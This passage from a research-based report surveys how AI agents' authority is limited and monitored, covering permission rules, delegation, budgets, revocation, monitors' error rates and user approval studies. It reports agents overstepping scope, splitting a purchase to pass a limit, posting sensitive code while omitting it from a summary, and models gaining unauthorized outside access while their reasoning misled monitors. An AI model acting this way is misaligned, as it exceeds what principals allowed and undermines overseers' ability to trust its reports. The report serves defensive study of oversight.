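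OAuth's usual permissions are also coarse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a permission to read files, which does not restrict the purpose, the recipients or the number of uses, or end access when the task ends. Some limits cannot be written down in advance. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer a quarter of a bank balance. No fixed permission can contain the right amount, because it depends on the balance at the time of the transfer. The paper proposes treating the task itself as the authorization, so that the bank accepts only the steps the task implies and no permission remains afterwards.

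### Rules over tools and arguments

Progent uses rules that a gateway can check mechanically. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. For the purchasing agent, two rules might be:

*allow place_order when vendor is on the approved list and total ≤ 500*

*forbid place_order when category = gift card*

Progent first applies the rules that forbid calls, then the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that matches neither. Conditions on a call's arguments let these rules permit some uses of a tool and block others. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a simpler defense that removes whole tools the task does not seem to need. That defense stopped fewer attacks and interfered more with ordinary work, because it had to block a tool entirely or permit every use of it.

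Writing rules for every task by hand would take too long, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program, called an SMT solver, then works out whether each change would permit any call that the old rules did not. If not, the change takes effect automatically. If so, it needs approval. Writing *A(P)* for the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the policies between one approval and the next satisfy:

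*A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …*

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that a coworker has emailed. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list turns out to require reading other mail and posting a summary on Slack, so the agent needs a broader policy, which requires approval. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to allow messages to that name only.

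Shi and colleagues tested Progent against prompt injection, using agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, a test with tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, attacks succeeded 39.9 percent of the time without a defense and 1.0 percent with Progent. On a second test, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The agents did their ordinary tasks about as well with Progent as without it. These runs imitated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion of the policy. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to consider.

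The improvement is smaller for models that already resist attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 6.8 percent of the time without Progent and 0.5 percent of the time with it.

Both tests measure attacks, but most of the pressures in AuthorizationBench involved no attacker, and agents overstepped more often under these ordinary pressures. Progent might well have prevented the deletion of Emily's promotional emails, since a request for suggestions gives the policy writer no reason to allow deletion. The instruction "Keep the office stocked" is harder to turn into rules, because the model that writes them has to interpret the same vague phrase as the agent. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can produce rules that are too broad. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that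 Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them.

### Matching permissions to the task

Under OAuth, the server that issues tokens receives an agent's permission requests but not a description of its task, so it can't check whether the task requires those permissions. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending the user's original words to that server, where a language model checks whether each requested tool suits the task.

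The test used tools from 12 real collections. GPT-4o wrote tasks that required one, two or three of these tools without naming them. The matching model, also GPT-4o, then judged a mixture of suitable and unsuitable requests. It was correct on 96 percent of requests when the task needed one tool, 86 percent when it needed two and 72 percent when it needed three.

Most of the decline came from the model refusing tools that the task needed. On the three-tool tasks, it approved 57 percent of the necessary tools. If its decisions were independent, it would approve all three about 19 percent of the time (0.57³), leaving 81 percent of tasks without at least one necessary tool. El Helou and colleagues report a cumulative rate of 78 percent. The model also approved unsuitable tools, which made up about one in five of its approvals for these tasks.

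The model did better with clearer requests. It approved 86 percent of the necessary tools for three-tool tasks in a public set whose tasks tend to spell out each step. A manager who writes "check the storeroom list, compare the three vendors and order the cheapest" should therefore get permissions that fit the task better than one who writes "sort out the toner."

*CAPMAS* (2026) reports a better result with a small model trained for the purpose. On tasks from El Helou and colleagues' collection and one other, the model selected exactly the right set of permissions about 91 percent of the time, in 17 milliseconds. The two results are not directly comparable, because one model judged requests and the other chose permissions from scratch. A model that makes an error in about one task out of eleven is too unreliable to act on its own choices, but it may be good enough to draft permissions for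 a person to check.

| Mechanism | Test | Result | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation tokens (South and colleagues) | None | None | Whether services would adopt and enforce them |
| Tokens limited to a task (*Compromise Is Not Consequence*) | Eight planned cases of valid and invalid use | All eight correct | Whether the limits suit the task |
| Rules over tools and arguments (Shi and colleagues) | Two sets of prompt-injection attacks | Success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% and from 70.3% to 3.9% | Overstepping without an attacker |
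| A model that judges requested tools (El Helou and colleagues) | Tasks needing one, two or three tools | 96%, 86% and 72% of requests judged correctly | Conversations and tasks needing four or more tools |
| A trained model that chooses permissions (*CAPMAS*) | Tasks from two collections | About 91% exact sets | How much harm the other 9% would do |

No mechanism in the table covers the whole path from a request to its effect, and Zhou and Zhang find that limits can be lost between one mechanism and the next. In their example, a user permits an agent to send a summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential that permits sending mail to anyone. The mail service verifies the credential and would accept it even if the agent sent the summary to Bob instead. The purchasing agent has the same problem if its $500 limit is in the company's policy but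 the vendor's website receives only a login. Either the vendor must enforce the limit, or the gateway must check it before the order leaves the company.

### What a sub-agent may inherit

An agent that hands over part of its task should hand over no more authority than it has. Security researchers call the narrowing of authority along such a chain attenuation. *Bounded Agents* (2026) defines a scope as four sets: permitted resources *R*, permitted types of action *A*, permitted classes of data *D*, and prohibited combinations of actions *X*. When one agent delegates to another, the resulting scope is:

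*(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)*

The sub-agent keeps only the permissions found in both its own scope and the delegating agent's, and it inherits every prohibition from either. Suppose the purchasing agent may search, order and return goods at three vendors, and it uses a sub-agent to compare prices. The sub-agent's own settings allow it to search at ten vendors and to post reviews. After delegation, it can search at the three approved vendors and do nothing else. Further delegation cannot widen this scope.

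Bucci warns against forbidding delegation altogether, because agents that cannot pass on a limited permission will tend to share their full credentials instead. Bucci also notes that an agent with several permissions may combine them to do something that none of the people who granted them intended, so checking each permission separately is not enough.

Models may be able to learn to delegate narrowly. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a trained model that had to decide whether satellite images justified changing a property boundary. The model gave three sub-agents (an image analyst, a survey analyst and a legal analyst) access to the particular tools and files each one needed, and still completed the task. This is a single case, and a company would want the gateway to enforce the subset rule even if its agent usually delegates well.

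The subset rule is also harder to enforce across organizations. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common sign-in standard, requires services to validate the whole chain of delegation and confirm that no step adds permissions. *AI Identity* (2026) found no production-ready standard that lets every service in such a chain trace the authority back to the person who granted it.

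The subset rule also doesn't protect a shared budget, which needs one running total for all the sub-agents. The timing of the check matters too. Suppose the company has spent $1,500 this month and two sub-agents each propose a $400 order at the same moment. If the gateway checks both orders before recording either, each appears to bring the total to $1,900, but together they bring it to $2,300.

Zhou and Zhang recommend that the gateway check the remaining amount and reserve part of it in one indivisible step. If *S* is the amount spent, *H* the amount held for orders in progress and *x* the new order, the test becomes:

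*S + H + x ≤ 2,000*

The first sub-agent's order raises *H* to $400. The second would then bring the total to $2,300, so the gateway refuses it.

Retries can also cause an agent to exceed its budget. If the stationer's website times out, the order may or may not have gone through. Ordinary software can repeat the request with the same identifier, which lets the seller recognize a duplicate. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent might instead respond to the timeout by changing its plan. It could order the toner from another vendor under a new identifier, and the company could receive both shipments. The gateway should keep the first $450 on hold until the stationer confirms whether the original order went through.

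### Expiry and revocation during a task

An expiry date limits how long a forgotten permission can do damage. Bucci regards it as a practical safeguard but holds that the real test is whether the reason for granting the permission still applies. If a company authorizes its agent to buy supplies for a conference and the event is canceled, the agent's credential may remain valid for weeks. Its purchases will still pass every check, although the supplies are no longer needed.

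One approach is to record the approved task as a separate object that the principal can revoke. Under IETF's *OAuth Mission* (2026), an early draft of an internet standard, the server issues no further tokens for a task once the principal revokes it. The draft leaves checks on individual actions to a different layer of software, and describes revocation of the task as sufficient on its own only for low-risk work with narrow permissions and short-lived tokens. Ibrahim and Li instead attach conditions to the delegation, such as "only inside the corporate network," and evaluate them on every request. An employee's email agent would lose access as soon as it ran outside that network, without anyone revoking it.

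If the company revokes the purchasing agent's authority, any sub-agent working only under that authority should lose access too. But a price-comparison agent that also works for the travel department should keep the access it has through that department. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that traces the paths of delegation and preserves a sub-agent's access as long as one independent path remains.

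What revocation can still prevent depends on how far the action has gone. Zhou and Zhang distinguish several cases, which look like this for the purchasing agent:

| When the manager revokes authority | What revocation achieves | What else the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent places the order | The gateway refuses it | Nothing |
| After the order reaches the vendor | It blocks any retry | Ask the vendor to cancel |
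| After a timeout with no reply | It blocks any retry | Find out whether the order went through |
| After the agent has read the price list | It blocks further reading | Control what the agent does with its copy |
| After the agent has sent the price list to a vendor | It blocks further sending | Nothing can recall the information |

A purchasing agent's gateway can safely block any request it cannot check, because a late toner delivery is a small problem. Bucci allows exceptions, such as emergency access, where stopping would do more harm than continuing, provided that someone designs and justifies them in advance.

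### A $900 purchase in two orders

Suppose the agent tries to order a label printer and accessories from an approved vendor for a total of $900. The gateway refuses the order because it exceeds the $500 per-order limit. The agent then orders the printer and the accessories separately, for $450 each. Each order passes the per-order check, and together they fit within the monthly budget. The agent may have split the order without intending to evade the limit, by following the advice to try other arguments.

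A gateway that checks each order separately cannot catch this, so it has to keep a history of orders. The company could add a rule that requires approval when a new order would bring the total ordered from the same vendor in the past seven days above $500. The second order would bring that total to $900, so the gateway would hold it for a manager.

The new rule will also stop some innocent purchases. If the agent buys $300 of paper on Monday and $250 of toner on Thursday, the $550 total exceeds the limit, even though the company would have accepted both orders. The rule can also miss real splits, such as when the agent uses two vendors or waits eight days. Covering all vendors and a whole month would close these gaps, but it would turn the $500 order limit into a $500 monthly limit, a quarter of what the company meant to allow. The company is therefore better off keeping the window modest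 and sending flagged purchases to a manager for approval instead of refusing them. The request should show both orders, because the manager might approve the second without question if it appeared alone.

An agent may have good reason to read the payroll file for one task and to email a vendor for another, but the company would not want it to read the file and then email the vendor in a single task. *Bounded Agents* addresses this by prohibiting certain combinations of actions. The system records what the agent has done in the session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. It can guarantee this only if someone has listed the right pairs and the system decides on requests one at a time. The categories of action must also be narrow enough. If "send" covers both a message to a colleague and a message to a vendor, the rule must block both or neither.

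Zhou and Zhang describe several other systems that check sequences of actions. All of them can relate only the calls they observe to one another, so the history will be incomplete if an employee buys the accessories with a personal card or the agent uses a tool that bypasses the gateway.

### The permitted purchase nobody wanted

Even a gateway with a perfect history would miss some mistakes. Suppose the company is moving to a new building next month, and the agent orders $480 of letterhead printed with the old address. The vendor is on the list, letterhead is an office supply, the order is within every limit, and nobody has revoked the agent's authority. The order still wastes money, and a sensible clerk who had heard about the move would not have placed it.

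A rule against printing the old address would have prevented this, but only if someone had thought to write it beforehand. Bucci treats such cases as a distinct kind of failure, in which the system correctly authorizes and executes an instruction but the result goes against what the person wanted. Shi and colleagues similarly state that Progent does not protect against manipulation that stays within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading an agent to favor one seller's product among several acceptable ones.

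The letterhead order may have been authorized. If nobody told the agent about the company's move, the agent bought what it was asked to buy, and the company bears a residual loss. If the company did tell the agent, the agent could hardly have believed that the company wanted the old address, and it probably lacked actual authority. The gateway's record of the order would look the same in both cases, so such purchases have to be found through monitoring and review.

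### What deployed systems check now

The finer controls described here come mostly from research. Zhou and Zhang note that emerging industry standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another cover identity and coarse permissions, while the systems they survey tie authority to specific operations.

A survey published in August 2026 by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an industry research firm, suggests that many organizations have not closed this gap. Of its 202 respondents, 65 percent had seen agents act outside their scope, and only about a third checked authorization at the moment of action. A security vendor commissioned the survey, and companies that sell such checks benefit if the problem looks common and few organizations appear to have addressed it. The overall pattern is plausible, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

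## What can monitoring detect, and how soon?

Monitoring means recording what agents do and searching the records for violations, either during the work or afterwards. It can detect mistakes that no rule anticipated, but it often detects them late, and many of its alerts may be false. For example, the letterhead printed with the old address passed every check at the gateway. The company might discover the mistake in its records, if somebody reads them, or when the box arrives next week.

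### What each record can prove

An operator can record the principal's requests, the agent's tool calls with their arguments, the changes those calls make, and the reasoning the model writes before it acts. For the letterhead order, these records would show the following.

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's messages | What the company asked for in writing | What a manager said in the corridor |
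| Tool call and arguments | That the agent requested letterhead for $480 | Whether the order went through |
| Change of state | That the vendor accepted the order and charged the card | Whether anyone wanted it |
| Stated reasoning | What the model wrote about the office move, if anything | Whether that text explains the order |

To establish a violation, the operator has to compare what the agent did with what the principal authorized. The audit by Lim and Neo gives a usable procedure, in which a judge must name the mandate that covers each change of state or say that none does. "Go ahead" authorizes what the agent has just proposed, but nothing it did earlier. Questions, silence, approval of a different piece of work, and the agent's own view that the user "clearly wanted" the change don't count as mandates.

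A monitor can't tell from a tool call alone whether the agent had permission to make it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests monitors on 50 scenarios, each presenting the same operation under four authorization contexts. The letterhead order, for instance, might follow a manager's request this morning or a manager's cancellation last week. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves more generally that if two cases produce identical observations, even a more capable monitor cannot tell them apart. Evidence that distinguishes the cases removes this limit. A better model reading only the gateway's log would therefore not catch the letterhead order, but an ordinary model might if it also had the email announcing the move.

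The contents of a record also depend on where the operator collects it. According to *guardscope* (2026), a gateway receives tool requests in full detail, but some actions bypass it. Monitoring in the kernel, the core of the operating system, records nearly every action but not its content, and it mixes the agent's activity with that of unrelated programs. Kernel records might show that the agent contacted the stationer at 2:14 but not what it ordered. To get complete and meaningful records, an operator needs to collect both kinds and match them.

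The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for either. The AuthorizationBench agent that posted sensitive code on a forum, for example, mentioned only the correct fix in its summary. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* quotes Paul Cragg, of the security firm NormCyber, who advises companies to log every action in a store the agent cannot alter and to check outcomes against that log.

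An agent's stated reasoning can help a monitor or mislead it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic later ran a monitor over three of the transcripts. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions of one model, Claude Mythos 5, whose reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. But in another incident, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused. These results suggest running a monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigating whenever either version raises an alarm.

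OpenAI has also stated that reasoning became less reliable to monitor in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026.

### Rules, baselines, reviewers and samples

A rule-based alert fires when the records match a written condition, such as three orders in an hour. Simple checks are fast enough to run on every action. *NEXUS* (2026) describes a monitor that applies a small statistical formula to an agent's proposed plan, and reports a median time of 0.2 milliseconds per decision. But the monitor could not separate harmful requests from harmless ones when both led to the same plan.

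Drift detection compares an agent's recent behavior with its own history. Suppose that last month 70 percent of the purchasing agent's tool calls were catalog searches, 25 percent were orders and 5 percent were returns. This week the shares are 40, 40 and 20 percent. One common measure of the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *p* and *q* are the old and new shares, and *m* is the average of the two for each kind of call, it is:

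*½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)*

The result is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for patterns with nothing in common, and here it is about 0.08. The operator has to decide whether 0.08 is high enough to trigger an alert. The number does not indicate whether the agent did anything wrong; returns may have risen because a vendor shipped the wrong toner, for example. If the agent has been overspending since its first day, the baseline includes that overspending.

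A monitor can also estimate the chance that a sequence of actions will end in a violation. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tracks which data an agent has accessed, which capabilities it has used and whether its actions are reversible. It treats these as the state of a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. Suppose an agent has read customer records and must share a summary. If each step has a 2 percent chance of causing a violation, an 8 percent chance of finishing the job safely and a 90 percent chance of changing nothing, the chance that the job eventually ends in a violation is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.08), or 20 percent, although the next step looks fairly safe.

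In model-based review, a language model reads the request and the actions so far and judges whether the agent has stayed within its authority. The model can apply an instruction like "ask before using a new vendor," which a drift score cannot. It is also slower, and *DreamGuard* (2026) notes that the delay often reaches several seconds per step as the history grows.

The last method is to audit a random sample in depth. If agents take 10,000 actions a day and 50 are violations, a 2 percent sample contains one violation on average, and on about 36 percent of days it contains none (0.98⁵⁰). Sampling is therefore unlikely to catch any particular violation, but it works well for measuring how common violations are. Over 30 days the sample would contain about 30 violations in 6,000 actions, which puts the true rate at roughly 0.3 to 0.7 percent. The sample also includes violations that the other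 monitors missed, so the operator can estimate how many they miss in total.

### MI9, a worked architecture

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these methods in a design for large organizations. Most of the team worked on model risk at the bank Barclays. MI9's six parts would treat the purchasing agent as follows.

1. An index sets how closely to monitor the agent. The company scores it from 0 to 3 on twelve capabilities covering autonomy, adaptability and continuity between sessions, then divides the total by 36. A total of 15 gives 0.42, in the second of four tiers.
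2. Adapters translate the harness's records into a common format. It has three kinds of event: cognitive (such as setting a goal), action (such as a tool call) and coordination (such as starting a sub-agent).
3. An authorization monitor reconsiders the agent's permissions when its goal changes.
4. Sequence rules track events that must occur in a certain order.
5. A drift detector compares the agent's behavior with its usual behavior when pursuing the same goal.
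6. A containment system chooses among four responses: closer monitoring, a block on new plans while the current task finishes, removal of some tools, and a move to a simulated environment.

The responses are graded because stopping an agent abruptly can do damage. For example, shutting down a trading agent halfway through a trade may leave the bank exposed to a loss.

In one of MI9's sequence rules, a bank transfer puts the system into a "pending approval" state, and MI9 reports a violation if a manager doesn't approve the transfer within 60 seconds. This protects the money only if the bank separately holds the transfer until the manager approves it. If the bank sends the transfer immediately, the alert comes a minute after the money has left.

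The evaluation of MI9 used 1,033 scenarios invented by one language model. A second model wrote the logs, and a separate instance of the first scored the results. MI9 detected 99.8 percent of violations, compared with 94.0 and 68.5 percent for two combinations of existing tools. This is some evidence that the three kinds of event MI9 records contain information that ordinary software logs omit. The evaluation did not test live agents, real company traffic or harnesses that fail to report cognitive events. Wang, Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 still needs validation in live use and depends on thorough recording. Many of the scenarios were attacks, such as prompt injection and data poisoning, so the results are weak evidence of how well MI9 would detect an agent that oversteps while trying to help.

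MI9 stopped only 57.8 percent of the attempted violations. Even in a simulation, then, it detected about two in five without preventing them.

### The error rates of a deployed reviewer

The best-documented automatic reviewer in wide use is the "auto mode" in Anthropic's Claude Code, where a language model replaces most approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that actions that only read files proceed without review, as do edits inside the user's project, which version control can usually undo. Most other actions go through a quick filter that is biased toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again, reasoning before it decides.

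The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those calls. Adding the explanations and results made it worse at catching overeager actions. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest violations, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

| Test set | Error | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
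| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Violations missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | Violations missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more violations through. The 17 percent figure is the most relevant to authority but also the least certain, because it is based on only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorize the agent to overwrite the code's shared history.

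In later figures from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the reviewer blocked 89 percent of 1,053 planted commands. Its miss rate on deliberately difficult attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic improved the reviewer. However, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested an earlier version of auto mode on harder cases. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests that have a clear purpose but are vague about the target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode failed to stop 81.0 percent of those it should have blocked.

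Part of the reason is that auto mode does not review edits to project files, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. But even among the 160 actions it did review, it blocked only 29.7 percent of the violations, compared with 31.9 percent of the legitimate actions. On these tasks, a block was therefore practically no evidence that the agent had exceeded its authority.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figures and Anthropic's to the different workloads. This seems right, since most real tool calls are routine, while every AmPermBench request is deliberately ambiguous. A company whose managers write requests like "sort out the toner" should expect error rates somewhere between the two, and would need to test the reviewer on its own requests to find out its actual rates.

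### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alerts if violations are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and 0.5 percent of them exceed the agents' authority. A monitor that detects 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless actions would produce about 45 correct alerts and 199 false ones each day.

There are 50 violations, of which the monitor catches 45 and misses 5. There are 9,950 harmless actions, of which it flags 199. The company receives 244 alerts, and only 45 of them, about 18 percent, are real. If *v* is the share of actions that are violations, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is:

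*v·d ÷ (v·d + (1 − v)·f)*

The next table varies the assumptions. Its second row uses auto mode's published error rates.

| Violations | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Caught per day | Missed per day | False alerts per day | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 2% | 45 | 5 | 199 | 18% |
| 0.5% | 83% | 0.4% | 41.5 | 8.5 | 39.8 | 51% |
| 0.05% | 90% | 2% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 199.9 | 2% |

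Cutting the false alarm rate from 2 to 0.4 percent makes each alert much more likely to be real, even though the monitor misses more violations. In the last row, the agents improve but the monitor does not. The company then has a tenth as many violations but almost as many alerts, and nearly all of those alerts are false.

False positive rates can be compared only if they are defined the same way. MI9's evaluation reports a "false positive rate" of 0.0121 percent, but it divides false alarms by all detections instead of by harmless actions. The monitor in the first row would have a false positive rate of 82 percent by that definition.

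How much work a false alarm creates for people depends on what happens next. If a clerk spends three minutes on each of the 244 daily alerts, checking them takes more than 12 hours a day. Auto mode instead returns the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the job. A person becomes involved only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. False alarms still add up over a long task. If 2 percent of harmless actions trigger one, a harmless run of 35 actions has a 51 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.98³⁵). At 0.4 percent, the chance is 13 percent.

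### When an alert comes too late

An alert after an irreversible action only documents it. The record may help the company explain a loss or prevent the next one, but it cannot stop the first. Suppose *D* is the time from the action to the alert, *H* the time someone then needs to respond, and *R* the time during which the company can still undo the action. The alert can prevent a lasting loss only if:

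*D + H ≤ R*

If the vendor starts printing the letterhead an hour after the order, a monitor that runs every 15 minutes and a clerk who responds within 30 minutes will be in time to stop it, but a nightly review will be too late. At PocketOS, only a check before the deletion could have helped.

| The purchasing agent's action | How long the company can undo it | Slowest monitoring that still helps |
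|---|---|---|
| Edits a stock list that keeps old versions | Months | A monthly review |
| Orders paper with a 30-day return period | 30 days | A weekly review |
| Orders printed letterhead | Perhaps an hour | An alert within minutes |
| Sends a confidential price list to a vendor | Never | A check before the message leaves |

Ordinary detection scores can hide late interventions. The usual detection measures in *StepSafe* (2026) credit a monitor for an unsafe run if it intervenes at any step, so a monitor that always intervened one step too late would get full credit without preventing any violations. A separate measure counts the run as a successful attack unless the monitor intervenes at or before the harmful step. *DreamGuard* reports a more useful figure for its own system, which intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3 percent of long unsafe runs.

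An alarm can come too early to show whether an agent will act improperly. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes a detector that reads a model's internal states while the agent works. In one case, a patient asked an agent to optimize the settings of a neural implant, and the detector's score was above its threshold at the request, before the agent had done anything. The agent might still have refused or asked for confirmation. A monitor that stops every run at that point will also stop agents that were about to act properly.

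The operator can also allow more time to undo an action, which may be easier than speeding up detection. The test system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) rolls back any command that the reviewer blocks. A company could hold outgoing mail for ten minutes or keep deleted files for a month. The PocketOS case shows that the agent must not be able to delete the backup copy.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) sets out instructions that let an agent take local, reversible actions freely. The agent must ask before taking actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or visible to other people, such as sending messages. Operators could use the same categories to decide which actions a monitor must clear in advance.

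Keeping logs doesn't guarantee that anyone finds a violation soon. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Zack Korman, who runs the security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that OpenAI had all the logs and still failed to catch it. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress wrote in a letter that the earliest of the three incidents Anthropic first disclosed went undetected for roughly three months. The office also wrote that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic didn't find a fourth incident until August, about seven months after it happened, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts.

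It then widened the search. A first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

### What the laboratories changed in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI instructed it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model also published them publicly on GitHub, because the benchmark's instructions called for that. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was solving. OpenAI uses this second case to show that a series of steps can each look acceptable but together lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

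OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and let users see more of what the model had done. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were low in severity. OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and notes that the model might not repeat the behavior in a replay.

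Before its own incidents, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had ended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a new monitor operates during its internal security evaluations. If a model tries to leave its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents. It now asks outside testers to state in every prompt what is in scope, and to give the monitor the same information.

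In later tests on the incidents, Anthropic found that the new blocking monitors caught the behavior reliably. Anthropic built them with these failures in mind, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch new kinds of failure. Auto mode, which Anthropic had designed for other purposes, would have blocked 66 percent of the actions in one incident, 55 percent in another and only 7 percent in a third. Anthropic suggests that the third looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the reviewer had instructions to allow.

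The usefulness of better monitors also depends on how people respond to their alerts. Anthropic used automated monitors to check the environments in which it trains its models, but in some cases human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer.

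## How well do people supervise agents?

An approval prompt asks a person to allow or deny one action before it happens, so it protects the principal only if that person decides well. The simulated principal in AuthorizationBench denied every out-of-scope action, but real people often approve them.

### Three ways of giving permission

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well people without software backgrounds control an everyday assistant. The 113 participants all supervised the same 18 actions in a simulated day, from sorting an inbox to booking a ride to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

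The participants worked under one of three designs:

- **Approval of every action.** The participant allowed or denied all 18.
- **Automated review.** A language model let 8 actions through and sent the other 10, including all 7 overreach actions, to the participant.
- **Standing rules.** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four classes of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these classes and ran automatically.

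| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Agents completed a high share of the necessary actions under all three designs. Yan had predicted that standing rules would save time and match people's earlier preferences better than automated review, but the results supported neither prediction.

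### Why the standing rules blocked so little

Most of the rules left the decision to the participants. Of the 140 rules they wrote, 114 (81 percent) were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The 35 participants faced a total of 245 overreach actions. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The "ask" rules left the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133. These approvals accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

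Yan explains this as a gap between preference and commitment. "Ask" expresses a preference for deciding case by case, but it commits the user to nothing, so the protection depends on what the user decides later. By itself it stops no action, even though it looks like a cautious middle option between "allow" and "never". For private information, both of the actions in the simulated day were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything useful. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", and 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable, because they couldn't know in advance what would happen that day.

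Yan's account explains why participants with standing rules still had to make so many decisions. It does not explain why they approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about, when participants who were asked about every action approved only 40 percent. Selection could explain part of the gap, because a participant who felt strongly about deletions could choose "never" and would then see no deletion prompts. But it can't explain all of it, because even counting the actions that the rules settled automatically, 60 percent of overreach ran under standing rules, compared with 40 percent when participants were asked about every action. Fatigue is an unlikely cause, since participants with standing rules answered fewer prompts. Perhaps writing a careful-looking rule made them less careful afterwards, but the study did not test this.

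A user who approves an action also authorizes it, so those 133 actions were within the agent's authority by the time they ran. Some of them were probably welcome. All 31 participants with standing rules who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, as did 88 percent of those asked to approve every action. Without that call, the approval rates are 32 percent when participants were asked to approve every action, 40 percent with automated review and 61 percent with standing rules, so the pattern doesn't depend on it.

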